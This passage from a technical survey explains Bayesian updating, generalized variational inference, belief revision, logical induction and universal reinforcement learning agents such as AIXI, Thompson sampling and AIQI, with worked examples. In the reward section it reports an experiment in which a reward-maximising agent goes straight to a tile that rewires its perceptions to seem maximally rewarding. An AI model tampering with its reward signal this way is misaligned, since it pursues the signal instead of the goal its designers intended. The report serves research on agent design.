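Every expectation here comes from the agent's own prior, so an agent with a terrible prior will expect conditionalising to serve it well and may be wrong. The argument also relies on the norm of maximising expected value, which some decision theorists reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reports that when Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow substituted a theory that permits aversion to risk, conditionalising was no longer the best plan. Ray Briggs and Richard Pettigrew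 avoid expectations. They add the prior's score to the plan's and show that, for a broad family of scores, if the plan is not to conditionalise, some other prior and plan together do better in every possible world.

Like the betting argument, these results concern plans. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew instead consider an agent that has already learned E and picks the posterior with the best expected score, averaging only over the worlds where E is true. That posterior is P(· | E), whether or not the agent ever had a plan.

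All of these arguments also assume that the agent learns its evidence with certainty. Richard Jeffrey objected that a glimpse in poor light may leave an agent only 80% sure that a flip was heads. His rule takes that 80% as given and uses it to weight the two conditional forecasts, giving a new forecast of 0.8 × 0.5625 + 0.2 × 0.4375, or 0.5375. A version of the betting argument supports Jeffrey's rule, but accuracy supports it less clearly. Suppose the agent considers only posteriors that give heads 80% and adopts the one with the best expected score under its prior. Pettigrew proved that this never yields Jeffrey's rule if the score is strictly proper and adds up separate scores for every proposition. Log loss on complete outcomes does yield the rule, but it is not additive in that sense.

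In simulations by Igor Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers, members of a group tossed coins with a shared unknown bias, updated on their own tosses, and then averaged their probabilities with those of other members. The group's expected accuracy was higher when members gave extra probability to the hypothesis that best explained their tosses than when they updated by Bayes' rule. This seems to be evidence against the rule. Pettigrew replies that averaging also departs from Bayes' rule and is a poor way to learn from other people's opinions, and that the extra probability compensates for the averaging.

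### Bayes' rule as a minimisation

There is another route to the same posterior, which several mathematicians and statisticians found independently from the 1970s onwards. Let q be any set of weights on the hypotheses, and give it the cost

F(q) = Σ q(h) · (−ln L(x | h)) + KL(q ‖ w)

The first term is the average misfit to the data, and the second is the divergence from the prior. Writing out the KL divergence and combining the logarithms gives

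F(q) = Σ q(h) · ln( q(h) / (w(h) · L(x | h)) )

By Bayes' rule, w(h) · L(x | h) equals the posterior weight of h times ξ(x), the mixture's probability for the data. Substituting this,

F(q) = KL(q ‖ posterior) − ln ξ(x)

The last term does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q is the posterior. The posterior therefore minimizes the whole expression, and the minimum is −ln ξ(x). For the coin that landed heads, heads, tails, the values in natural-log units are as follows.

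| Weights on 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | Misfit | Divergence from prior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior: 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2.295 | 0 | 2.295 |
| Posterior: 0.107, 0.571, 0.321 | 2.147 | 0.066 | 2.213 |
| Fair coin only | 2.079 | 0.693 | 2.773 |
| 0.75 coin only | 1.962 | 1.386 | 3.348 |

The minimum, 2.213, is minus the natural logarithm of 0.109. Dividing it by ln 2 gives 3.19 bits, the agent's total loss when it forecast the three flips one by one. Without the divergence term, the lowest value would come from putting all the weight on the 0.75 coin, which fits best.

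The equation shows what one accepts by using Bayes' rule, though it adds no new argument for the rule. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, stress that the posterior is appropriate for a problem exactly when the objective it minimises is appropriate. A designer can alter three parts of that objective: the measure of misfit, the divergence, and the set of weights over which to minimise.

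### A loss in place of the likelihood

Sometimes an agent wants to learn one fact about a population without modelling the rest. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replace minus the log-likelihood with any loss l(θ, x) that links the quantity of interest, θ, to an observation x. The minimisation then gives

w(θ | x) ∝ w(θ) · exp(−l(θ, x))

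For a median, the natural loss is the distance |θ − x|, because the median is the value with the smallest average distance from the population. Suppose three passengers waited 3, 4 and 20 minutes for a bus, and the agent gives equal weight to medians of 4, 6 and 8 minutes. The total distances are 17, 19 and 21, so the new weights are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. These weights would be the same if the longest wait had been 2,000 minutes. With a Gaussian likelihood with a standard deviation of one minute, the agent would put nearly all the weight on 8, although two of the three passengers waited no more than 4 minutes.

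A Laplace likelihood of scale 1 would produce the same numbers as the distance loss, but it would commit the agent to a claim about how waiting times vary. Bissiri and colleagues assume only that θ is the value with the lowest expected loss. Some losses match no likelihood. For example, if a loss on the real line is bounded above, exp(−l) always stays above some positive number, so it cannot be rescaled into a probability distribution over observations.

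Unlike a likelihood, a loss has no natural scale, so somebody has to decide how much weight one unit of loss gets relative to the prior. If the agent records the same waits in hours instead of minutes, every distance shrinks by a factor of 60, and the weights become 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32. Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to set the multiplier on the loss, and later work chooses it to protect an agent whose hypotheses are all false.

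They defend the exponential form with a coherence condition, which requires the agent to reach the same weights whether it processes two observations together or one after the other. They prove that if the agent meets this condition and minimizes the sum of expected loss and some divergence from the prior, the divergence must be KL.

The tempered update meets the condition, since it only multiplies the log-likelihood by one half, yet the bookmaker above can take $2.37 from the tempered agent. The two arguments use different notions of coherence. The bookmaker's profit depends on the agent also using its weights and hypotheses to price bets on the coin. If an agent has weights on possible medians but no probabilities for individual waiting times, it offers no such prices to exploit, but it also cannot forecast the next passenger's wait.

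### Other divergences, and fewer posteriors

Knoblauch and colleagues change all three parts at once and call the result the Rule of Three. In their account, Bayes' rule assumes a prior that expresses everything the agent knows, a correct likelihood and unlimited computation. Changing the divergence can reduce the effect of a poor prior, changing the loss can reduce the effect of a poor likelihood, and restricting the set of posteriors can make the calculation feasible.

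Any divergence other than KL violates the coherence condition. The simplest example reverses the two arguments, using KL(w ‖ q) instead of KL(q ‖ w). The result of updating on heads, heads, tails then depends on how the data arrive.

| Divergence | Three flips at once | One flip at a time |
|---|---|---|
| KL(q ‖ w), as in Bayes' rule | 0.107, 0.571, 0.321 | 0.107, 0.571, 0.321 |
| KL(w ‖ q) | 0.132, 0.551, 0.317 | 0.178, 0.488, 0.334 |

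A statistician who analyses one fixed dataset may accept this, but it is awkward for an agent that learns continually, because its beliefs would depend on how often it updated.

Restricting the set of posteriors is the most widely used of the three changes. A network with a million parameters has too many possible settings to store a weight for each. Variational inference picks a manageable family of distributions, such as independent Gaussians for each parameter, and finds the member with the lowest F. Since F(q) equals KL(q ‖ posterior) plus a constant, this is also the member closest to the true posterior in KL divergence. In the extreme case where the agent must put all its weight on one coin, the fair coin has the lowest F in the earlier table, at 2.773. It is also the most probable coin under the full posterior, so trusting only the most probable hypothesis is a special case of restricting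 the set of posteriors.

Other approximations keep the family but measure closeness to the posterior with a different divergence. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that this is inconsistent, because anyone who wants the Bayesian posterior has accepted F as the objective, and variational inference already minimises F within a given family. They concede that the rival methods often work better in practice, possibly because F is the wrong objective for the beliefs one wants or because the family contains nothing close to the posterior. The second often happens with independent Gaussians, which tend to concentrate too tightly around one good setting. They recommend choosing an objective that directly favours the kind of posterior one wants, rather than using a rival approximation. In their experiments on Bayesian neural networks and on deep Gaussian processes, another layered model, such changes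 improved predictions over existing methods.

Khan and Rue (2023), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, extend the idea to algorithms that few people think of as Bayesian. They begin with a family of candidate posteriors and lower the cost by natural-gradient steps, which measure the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution, whatever numbers happen to describe it. Take Gaussians with a fixed variance of one, centred on a setting m of the network's parameters. Moving m is then the only way to lower the cost, and the natural gradient equals the ordinary one. If the slope of the loss at m also stands in for its average over the whole Gaussian, each step becomes

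m ← m − ρ · (slope of the loss at m)

where ρ is the step size and the loss includes a penalty from the prior. This is gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks. Estimating the slope from a random batch of data gives stochastic gradient descent. Letting the Gaussian's variance change as well leads to Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. By choosing other candidates and cruder approximations, Khan and Rue also recover the Kalman filter, which tracks a moving quantity through noisy measurements, and two standard tools of deep learning, RMSprop and dropout.

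The derivation of gradient descent fixes the variance in advance, so the algorithm does not learn how uncertain it should be. An optimiser's output is therefore not necessarily a posterior, even if the optimiser has a Bayesian derivation. Whether trained networks behave as if they followed Bayes' rule is a separate, empirical question.

### Rules without probabilities

An agent can also revise its beliefs without numbers. In belief revision theory, it ranks the possible worlds from most to least plausible and believes whatever is true in all the worlds at the top. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, compare three ways to change the ranking after an observation:

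- Conditioning deletes every world that the observation rules out.
- Lexicographic revision moves all the worlds that fit the observation above all those that do not, and otherwise keeps the order.
- Minimal revision moves only the most plausible of the fitting worlds to the top, and leaves the rest of the order alone.

Minimal revision disturbs the agent's opinions least, but it can fail to find the truth, as a small example from Baccini and colleagues shows. A bag of marbles illustrates the example. The bag holds only red marbles, only blue marbles, or both, and the agent draws one marble at a time and puts it back. The agent initially ranks "both" last. If the bag does hold both, conditioning deletes "only blue" at the first red marble and "only red" at the first blue one, leaving "both". Under minimal revision, a red marble moves "only red" to the top, and a blue one then moves "only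 blue" above it. The agent switches between these two false beliefs forever because its ranking keeps no record of the earlier colour. Ranking "both" higher does not solve the problem, because the agent could then never settle on one of the single-colour bags.

The standard of success here differs from Greaves and Wallace's. A method succeeds on a problem if, whichever world is actual, the agent eventually settles on that world permanently. This standard uses no prior, although whether a method succeeds can depend on the initial ranking. Baccini and colleagues prove that minimal revision does succeed, given a suitable ranking, whenever each world has a finite set of observations that would single it out. It also succeeds on any finite set of worlds if the agent can observe the absence of each feature as well as its presence. For example, a label on the bag reading "no blue marbles" would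 break the cycle.

The comparison changes when an observation can be mistaken. Suppose the bag holds only red marbles and the agent once mistakes a red marble for a blue one. Conditioning permanently rules out the true hypothesis. Lexicographic revision ends up ranking "both" highest, and later red marbles never change that. Minimal revision recovers at the next red marble because it does not retain earlier observations.

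Elimination also fails when no finite amount of data could refute any hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two rival claims, that all but finitely many swans are white and that all but finitely many are black. An agent that waits for a refutation can dismiss every black swan as an exception. A cruder rule, which switches claims once more than 70% of the swans seen so far have the other colour, does settle on the truth.

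### Learning by thinking

All the rules so far update on observations. An agent can also learn by working something out, and Bayes' rule has no step for that. Suppose one of the agent's hypotheses is a program that takes a week to calculate the probability of tomorrow's data. Bayes' rule treats the likelihood L(x | h) as given, but the agent has no posterior until the calculation ends. It then gains one without any new evidence.

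The probability axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that satisfies them is logically omniscient, meaning that it already knows every consequence of its assumptions. If an agent gave a theorem a probability of 0.9, a bookmaker who knew the proof could pay it $90 for a bet that pays $100 if the theorem is true, and be certain of a profit. Yet the encyclopedia's entry on Dutch books notes that a probability of 0.5 can seem more reasonable than full confidence when someone has found neither a proof nor a refutation.

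In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and a slow process of deduction reveals more theorems each day. The traders are computer programs that place orders based on the prices. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, defines a logical inductor by the condition that no trader that runs in polynomial time and has bounded risk can make unbounded profit. A program runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its task, which is the usual theoretical standard for a fast program.

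This is a weaker form of the Dutch book standard. A trader may win money from the market, even many times, as long as its total winnings stay below some limit. So the agent may be ignorant and make mistakes, but it may not go on making a mistake that a fast program could keep exploiting.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such prices exist by giving an algorithm that computes them. Each day it does the following:

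1. It adds another trader to the list it is simulating, and gives each one a limited budget.
2. It combines all their orders into those of a single firm.
3. It searches for prices at which the firm has almost nothing to gain, however the sentences turn out.

Suitable prices exist because each order must vary continuously with the price. Suppose one trader orders 0.8 − p shares in a sentence at price p, where a negative number means selling, and another orders 1 − 2p. Their combined order is 1.8 − 3p, which is zero at a price of $0.60. If the firm would still buy at $1, then $1 is a safe price, because no share pays more than that. The algorithm only approximates the right prices, but the permitted errors shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

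Bayes' rule is itself a market of this kind. Each of the three coins starts with money equal to its prior weight and divides it between heads and tails in proportion to its own probabilities. The 0.75 coin starts with $0.25 and spends three quarters of it on heads, at the mixture's price of $0.50 a share. If the flip is heads, it ends with $0.375, which is its posterior weight. A hypothesis in the sense used so far must give a probability to everything the agent might observe, whereas a trader in logical induction can bet on a few sentences and ignore the rest. New traders also join every day, so the set of traders need not be fixed at the start.

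One guarantee is that prices come to reflect patterns among theorems well before the individual theorems are proved. If a fast program can generate an endless list of provable sentences, the price of the n-th sentence on day n converges to $1, even if the deductive process will take far longer to reach the proofs. Roughly, if these prices kept dropping below $0.90, a trader could repeatedly buy one share, wait for the proof and make at least ten cents. Its profit would grow without limit while it never had more than $0.90 at risk, which the condition rules out. Levine suggests that an agent could use such prices to judge whether another program will cooperate with it while the proof is still out of reach.

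The logical induction algorithm is computable, unlike Solomonoff induction, but impractical. It must eventually simulate every fast trading program, and each day's search for prices takes enormous computation. Its guarantees hold in the limit and do not specify a day by which the prices will be good, so the prices on any given day may be useless. Shortcuts are also hard to justify. A Bayesian agent that drops a hypothesis with a tiny weight loses little more than its guarantee against that hypothesis. But a logical inductor that drops a trader with even a tiny budget may be dropping one whose profits would slowly grow without limit, and its prices would then no longer meet the condition.

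## What has to be added before the learner can act?

The learner described so far only predicts. To act, it also needs a set of available actions, rewards, a rule for weighing later rewards against earlier ones, and a planning method that uses all this to choose an action.

In general reinforcement learning, the usual setting for these models, the agent and its environment take turns. At step t the agent performs an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ, a number usually between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A hypothesis is now an environment, which assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward given the history and the latest action. A policy picks an action, or a distribution over actions, for each history. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the agent can see the full state of the world and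 can always return to states it has left. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) surveys agents that need neither assumption.

Reward represents the agent's preferences, and an agent that maximises reward pursues the reward signal, whatever produces it. Aslanides put such an agent in a grid world with a hidden reward dispenser and a tile that would alter the agent so that everything it perceived was maximally rewarding. The agent planned six steps ahead, and as soon as the tile came within that range, it stopped looking for the dispenser and went straight to the tile. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to a general class of utility functions over histories, so that the agent's goal need not be a sum of rewards.

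Rewards over an endless future can add up to infinity, so the agent also needs either a fixed lookahead or a discount. Geometric discounting multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, for some γ below 1. The value of a policy in an environment is then the expectation of

(1 − γ) · (rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …)

The factor 1 − γ keeps values between 0 and 1, so a reward of 0.5 at every step has a value of 0.5. With γ = 0.99, about the first 300 steps carry 95% of the total weight. These steps are called the effective horizon, and several of the algorithms below use its length to set how long they follow a plan.

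The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest value in the mixture ξ of all the environments in the class. Since the mixture is itself an environment, planning in it accounts for what the agent will learn as it acts. A standard puzzle that Veness and colleagues used as a test illustrates this. A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives a reward of −1 and a report of the tiger's location that is correct with probability 0.85. Suppose the game ends when the agent opens a door, and the agent can take at most three actions.

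| Plan | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Open a door at once | −45 |
| Listen once, then open the door that seems safe | −7.5 |
| Listen twice, then open the left door whatever the reports | −47 |
| Listen twice, then open the safe-looking door if the reports agree, or listen again if they do not | 2.72 |

The two reports agree with probability 0.745, and when they do, the agent is about 97% sure where the tiger is. Listening gives no reward by itself and helps only because the agent can base its last choice on what it has heard.

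### The AIXI formula

AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for the class of environments that Solomonoff induction suggests. In the version that Veness and colleagues give, with a lookahead of m steps, its action at time t is

aₜ = arg max_{aₜ} Σ_{oₜrₜ} … max_{aₜ₊ₘ} Σ_{oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ} [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum runs over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) = o₁r₁…oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

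- U is a universal Turing machine, which runs program q with the agent's actions as input. The last sum includes only programs that print exactly the observations and rewards in question, both those already received and those in one imagined future. A program of ℓ(q) bits contributes 2^(−ℓ(q)), as in Solomonoff induction.
- The square brackets hold the total reward in that imagined future.
- Each Σ over an observation and reward averages over what the environment might do next, and each max picks the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent will see each result before it chooses again, as in the tiger puzzle.
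- The arg max at the far left returns the action that begins the best plan. After performing it, AIXI receives the next observation and reward and calculates everything again.

The condition on q takes the place of an explicit Bayes' rule. It removes programs that contradict the past from the sum and leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged. Dividing by the total weight of the remaining programs would scale every action's score by the same factor, so the formula can omit that step. The programs receive actions as inputs and do not have to predict them, so AIXI does not treat its own choices as evidence. Each program is deterministic, but Veness and colleagues note that the formula is equivalent to one that averages over probabilistic environments, with weight 2⁻ᴷ for an environment of complexity K.

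### An agent sees only the results of what it does

The bounds on prediction errors still hold for AIXI. For any sequence of actions, the expected sum of squared errors in its forecasts is at most K ln 2, where K is the complexity of the true environment. But this bound covers only forecasts about the consequences of actions the agent took, so the agent can forecast these well and still choose very badly.

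Suppose an agent can choose between a safe option, which gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, and an option it has never tried. Under one hypothesis, with weight 0.01, the untried option gives a reward of 1 forever. Under the other, with weight 0.99, it gives 0 forever and the agent can't switch back. The expected reward per step is 0.5 for the safe option and 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01 for the untried one, so the Bayes-optimal agent takes the safe option. Both hypotheses predicted the 0.5 it receives, so the likelihoods are equal and the weights stay at 0.01 and 0.99. The agent therefore faces the same calculation at every later step.

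If the untried option gives a reward of 1, the agent loses 0.5 per step for as long as it runs. Its regret as a predictor is zero because it predicts every reward it receives perfectly. Making the agent more patient would not help, since the two values are the same for every discount factor.

The irreversibility matters as much as the pessimism. If the agent could return to the safe option after one bad step, trying the other option would have a value of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5γ, which exceeds 0.5 once γ reaches about 0.99. A patient agent would then try it and settle the question in one step. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AIXI as solving exploration implicitly, because it explores whenever it expects the information to raise its later rewards. That is true, but the expectation comes from the prior, and here the agent never collects the data that could correct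 the prior.

### Priors that no experience corrects

Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that changing the universal machine can make AIXI stick to almost any behaviour. They call the prior that does this dogmatic. For any computable policy π, such as always turning left, they define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows π, but gives 0 reward forever once the agent departs from π. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and scales the ordinary mixture down to ε/2, where ε is any small positive number.

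With ε = 0.01, the punishing environment has about 99% of the total weight. It keeps that share while the agent follows π, because it makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture until the agent departs. Any departure is worth at most about 0.0099, since the agent expects reward only in the remaining 1% of cases. The value of following π is the expected reward under the ordinary mixture. AIXI follows π as long as this value is above 0.01, so it departs only when it expects very little reward from continuing.

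This change of prior would hardly matter for a predictor. When ε = 0.01, an interpreter for the ordinary machine takes only about seven bits on the new one, so the new predictor's total loss would be at most about seven bits higher. But the same change can determine everything AIXI does. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. With a prior that is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI scores 1/3, which is worse than guessing. An AIXI that counted only the next reward would succeed at this task, because a threat about later rewards could not affect it.

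Their other construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Its machine reads m random bits at the start of each program and uses them to scramble the agent's first m actions before passing them on. If the agent chooses between 0 and 1, for example, each bit determines whether its choice is kept or reversed. The environment in effect receives m coin flips whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same value and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The machine is artificial, because all its programs are longer than m bits and the construction fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

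One might rule out both machines by requiring short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and some reference machine. Leike and Hutter reply that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, even one that always does nothing. Any rival to a policy π must act differently from π after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent acts as π would and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π there, so it does not dominate π.

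### What survives of AIXI as a standard

By definition, no policy has a higher expected reward than AIXI when the average is taken over all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's own prior. Genewein and colleagues say AIXI is optimal in precisely this sense, and stress that it does not earn the highest reward in every environment. The same average gives the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, on which AIXI has the top score if the agent and the measure use the same universal machine. Leike and Hutter show that a dogmatic AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on a measure that uses a different machine, and that a policy of doing nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score on a suitable measure.

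AIXI's estimate of the reward it will get by following its own policy also converges to the true value with probability one, but its estimates for other policies may stay wrong forever. In environments where the whole state is visible and every mistake is reversible, the Bayes-optimal policy converges to the best possible behaviour if the effective horizon grows without limit.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve as a gold standard. Genewein and colleagues use it as an upper bound on what any machine could achieve. They say the choice of universal machine is often considered irrelevant in the limit but may matter in practice. The dogmatic prior shows that, for an agent that acts, this choice can matter in the limit too. The bound holds for a fixed prior, but it doesn't identify one agent that is best under all priors.

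### Repairs and what they cost

No policy can be best in every environment from the start, so researchers use a weaker standard called asymptotic optimality. A policy meets it if, in every environment in the class, the gap between the policy's value and the best attainable value shrinks to zero over time. AIXI does not meet this standard, and all the known fixes make the agent explore more than is optimal under its own prior.

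Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one hypothesis at random according to the posterior weights, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that the expected gap between its value and the optimal value tends to zero in every environment in any countable class. The agent must keep each draw for a long stretch because some rewards appear only after many steps under the same policy.

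In the example with two options, each draw has a 1% chance of selecting the optimistic hypothesis, so after 69 draws the agent has more likely than not tried the unknown option. If that option gives a reward of 1, the agent is no longer held back by its prior. If the option leads to a reward of 0 forever, the agent is certain to become trapped eventually, yet it still counts as asymptotically optimal. This is because the definition compares the agent with the best anyone could do from its present position, and once it is trapped, the best possible reward is 0.

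A stricter test is regret, the total reward the agent loses by not knowing the true environment from the start. Leike and colleagues prove that if the environment always allows recovery from mistakes and the discount satisfies some minor conditions, the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step approaches zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that an assumption about recovery is unavoidable because an agent can get stuck in a trap in general environments.

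Thompson sampling also wastes time. Aslanides tested it in a ten-by-ten grid with one dispenser that paid out with probability 0.75. None of the 50 Thompson sampling runs found the dispenser in the first 50 steps, while the Bayesian agent started making progress much sooner. Thompson sampling still did better than Q-learning, a standard method that here explored at random.

Another repair, BayesExp, follows the Bayes-optimal policy but switches to exploring for one effective horizon whenever its expected information gain exceeds a threshold, which falls towards zero over time. The information gain is the drop in the entropy, or uncertainty, of the agent's weights. This measure matters because an agent that instead seeks percepts it considers improbable can get stuck watching noise, since random signals never stop being surprising. In Aslanides's tests, two such agents got stuck this way and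 stopped exploring, while one that sought to reduce its uncertainty about the hypotheses carried on. BayesExp is asymptotically optimal in a weaker sense, in which the gap vanishes on average over time. Leike and Hutter object that it must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

An optimistic agent acts on whichever remaining hypothesis predicts the most reward. It either receives that reward or learns something from the failed prediction. This approach can also achieve asymptotic optimality, but in the example the agent takes the untried option on its first move.

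A designer who knows more than the agent can instead let it practise in a simulator, or under a supervisor who can undo its mistakes, so that trying the unknown option does no lasting harm. The table compares the long-run reward per step under each approach.

| Approach | When it tries the unknown option | If the option pays 1 | If it is a trap | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Never | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
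| Thompson sampling | Even chance within 69 draws | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| BayesExp | When the threshold falls below about 0.08 bits | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Optimism | At once | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Protected trial | During the protected phase | 1 | 0.5 | 0.505 |

If the prior is well founded, the Bayes-optimal agent is right to stay where it is, and the three exploring agents do terribly. The exploring agents may do far better if the prior is arbitrary, as a dogmatic one is, because its pessimism then has no basis. Only the protected trial does well in both cases, but it requires somebody to build a simulator that is accurate about the very consequences in doubt, or to recognise irreversible actions before the agent takes them. Any trap that the trial did not cover is as dangerous after it ends as it was before.

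### An approximation that runs

Veness and colleagues built the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI by replacing both halves of its formula, the mixture over programs and the search through possible futures.

The agent considers prediction suffix trees up to some maximum depth instead of all programs. Each tree uses the last few bits of the history to select a forecast for the next bit. For example, one small tree uses only the last bit if it is 1, but also uses the bit before it if the last bit is 0. This gives three cases, for histories ending in 1, 00 and 10, and the tree stores how many zeros and ones have followed each. If *a* zeros and *b* ones have followed in that case, the tree's probability that the next bit is a one is (*b* + 1/2)/(*a* + *b* + 1).

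The prior favours small trees. A simple code describes the shape of each tree, and a tree whose code is n bits long has weight 2⁻ⁿ. If the maximum depth is 3, the tree just described has the code 10100 and a weight of 1/32. The number of trees grows roughly as 2 to the power 2ᴰ, where D is the maximum depth, but the context tree weighting algorithm computes the exact average over all of them with work proportional only to D. The agent uses its own actions as context for the trees but never updates the trees' counts in response to them.

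There are too many possible futures for the agent to search them all. The largest test, a version of the video game *Pac-Man*, has four actions and 65,536 possible observations, so looking four steps ahead would involve about 5 × 10²¹ futures, even before counting the possible rewards. The agent instead uses Monte Carlo tree search. It repeatedly samples an imagined future from its mixture and records the average reward that followed each action. It samples promising actions more often, but occasionally tries those it has sampled less. Beyond the part of the tree it has built, it chooses the imagined actions at random.

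Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine tasks. For eight of them, the table shows roughly how much experience and search time the agent needed to get close to the best possible score. The last column shows how the agent did when a simpler method replaced the tree search. This method averages the results of random play after each possible first action.

| Task | Steps of experience | Seconds per action | Average reward per step | With the simpler search |
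|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

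The agent matched or beat two earlier general-purpose learners on all eight tasks. Planning made a large difference only in the extended tiger task, where the agent has to listen while sitting down and then stand up before it can open a door. On most of the other tasks, an accurate model was enough. In *Pac-Man*, where the player sees only its immediate surroundings, the agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase them after eating a power pill.

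The trees cannot represent everything a program can, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. Bayes-optimal exploration also requires looking far ahead, which took too much computation. Instead, they made the agent act at random, very often at first and then less and less, and turned this off when measuring the scores. The theory behind the agent guarantees near-optimal average reward only where no mistake is permanent. All the tests met this condition. For example, a player who opens the tiger's door loses 100 points but can play again.

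### Hypotheses about returns

AIXI and its approximation both predict observations and then plan. Many practical systems instead learn directly how much reward tends to follow each action, which is called model-free learning. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the first proof that a model-free agent can be optimal in general environments. The proof is for an agent called AIQI.

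Given the history and an action, a hypothesis in AIQI assigns probabilities to the return, which is the discounted total of the rewards over the next H steps. It doesn't need to predict any observation. The agent keeps a Bayesian mixture of these hypotheses and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it computes the expected return of every action, without simulating the environment or searching through possible futures. It then takes the action with the highest expected return, except that with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.

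The agent learns the return from an action only H steps later, so it can't update after every step. Kim and Lee solve this with N separate mixtures that take turns, where N is at least H. Each mixture predicts once every N steps, by which time the result of its last prediction is known.

The return also depends on the agent's later actions, and so on its future predictions. The proof assumes that the hypothesis class contains the true distribution of returns under the agent's own behaviour, so the hypotheses must in effect cover the agent itself. Some classes meet this condition, but they rely on an idealised device called a reflective oracle.

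Under that assumption, Kim and Lee prove that for any tolerance ε, one can set the parameters so that the agent's value eventually comes within ε of the best attainable value with probability one, apart from a margin that shrinks to zero. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can do this in all environments for tolerances below 1/4. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, their conditions allow at most one random action per 10,000 steps, and require returns computed over 917 steps and about 1,300 mixtures. They also prove that AIQI comes within ε of Bayes-optimal value in the long run, and that several such agents playing together approach an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than ε by changing only its own policy.

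The proof depends on the random actions, which give every sequence of actions some chance of occurring. Accurate forecasts on the agent's actual path therefore eventually imply accurate forecasts off it. But each further step off the path multiplies the possible error by the number of actions divided by τ. With two actions and the settings above, the error could grow by a factor of 20,000 per step over about 390 steps, so the theorem gives no useful estimate of how long the agent needs. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent avoids traps. In the earlier example, AIQI would take the unknown option by chance after about 20,000 steps on average, whatever it led to.

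AIQI also does worse than AIXI when it learns from somebody else's actions. For example, a two-move game might give a reward of 1 for playing A twice, 0 for playing A and then anything else, and 0.2 for starting with B, whatever the second move. If the recorded player follows an opening A with a second A only one time in ten, starting with A has an average return of 0.1 in the records, so AIQI learns to prefer B. An agent that had learned the rules of the game from the same records would play A twice. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way even when AIXI would find the best policy.

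They also built a version that runs, using context tree weighting to predict returns, and compared it with the agent of Veness and colleagues on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. In eight runs of each, AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time because it spent none on search. The older agent can reach optimal play on these tasks, but needs orders of magnitude more computation. Genewein and colleagues cite AIQI as evidence that a good enough predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. They count this among the arguments that training ever larger predictive models might lead to general agents.

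## What happens when no hypothesis in the class is true?

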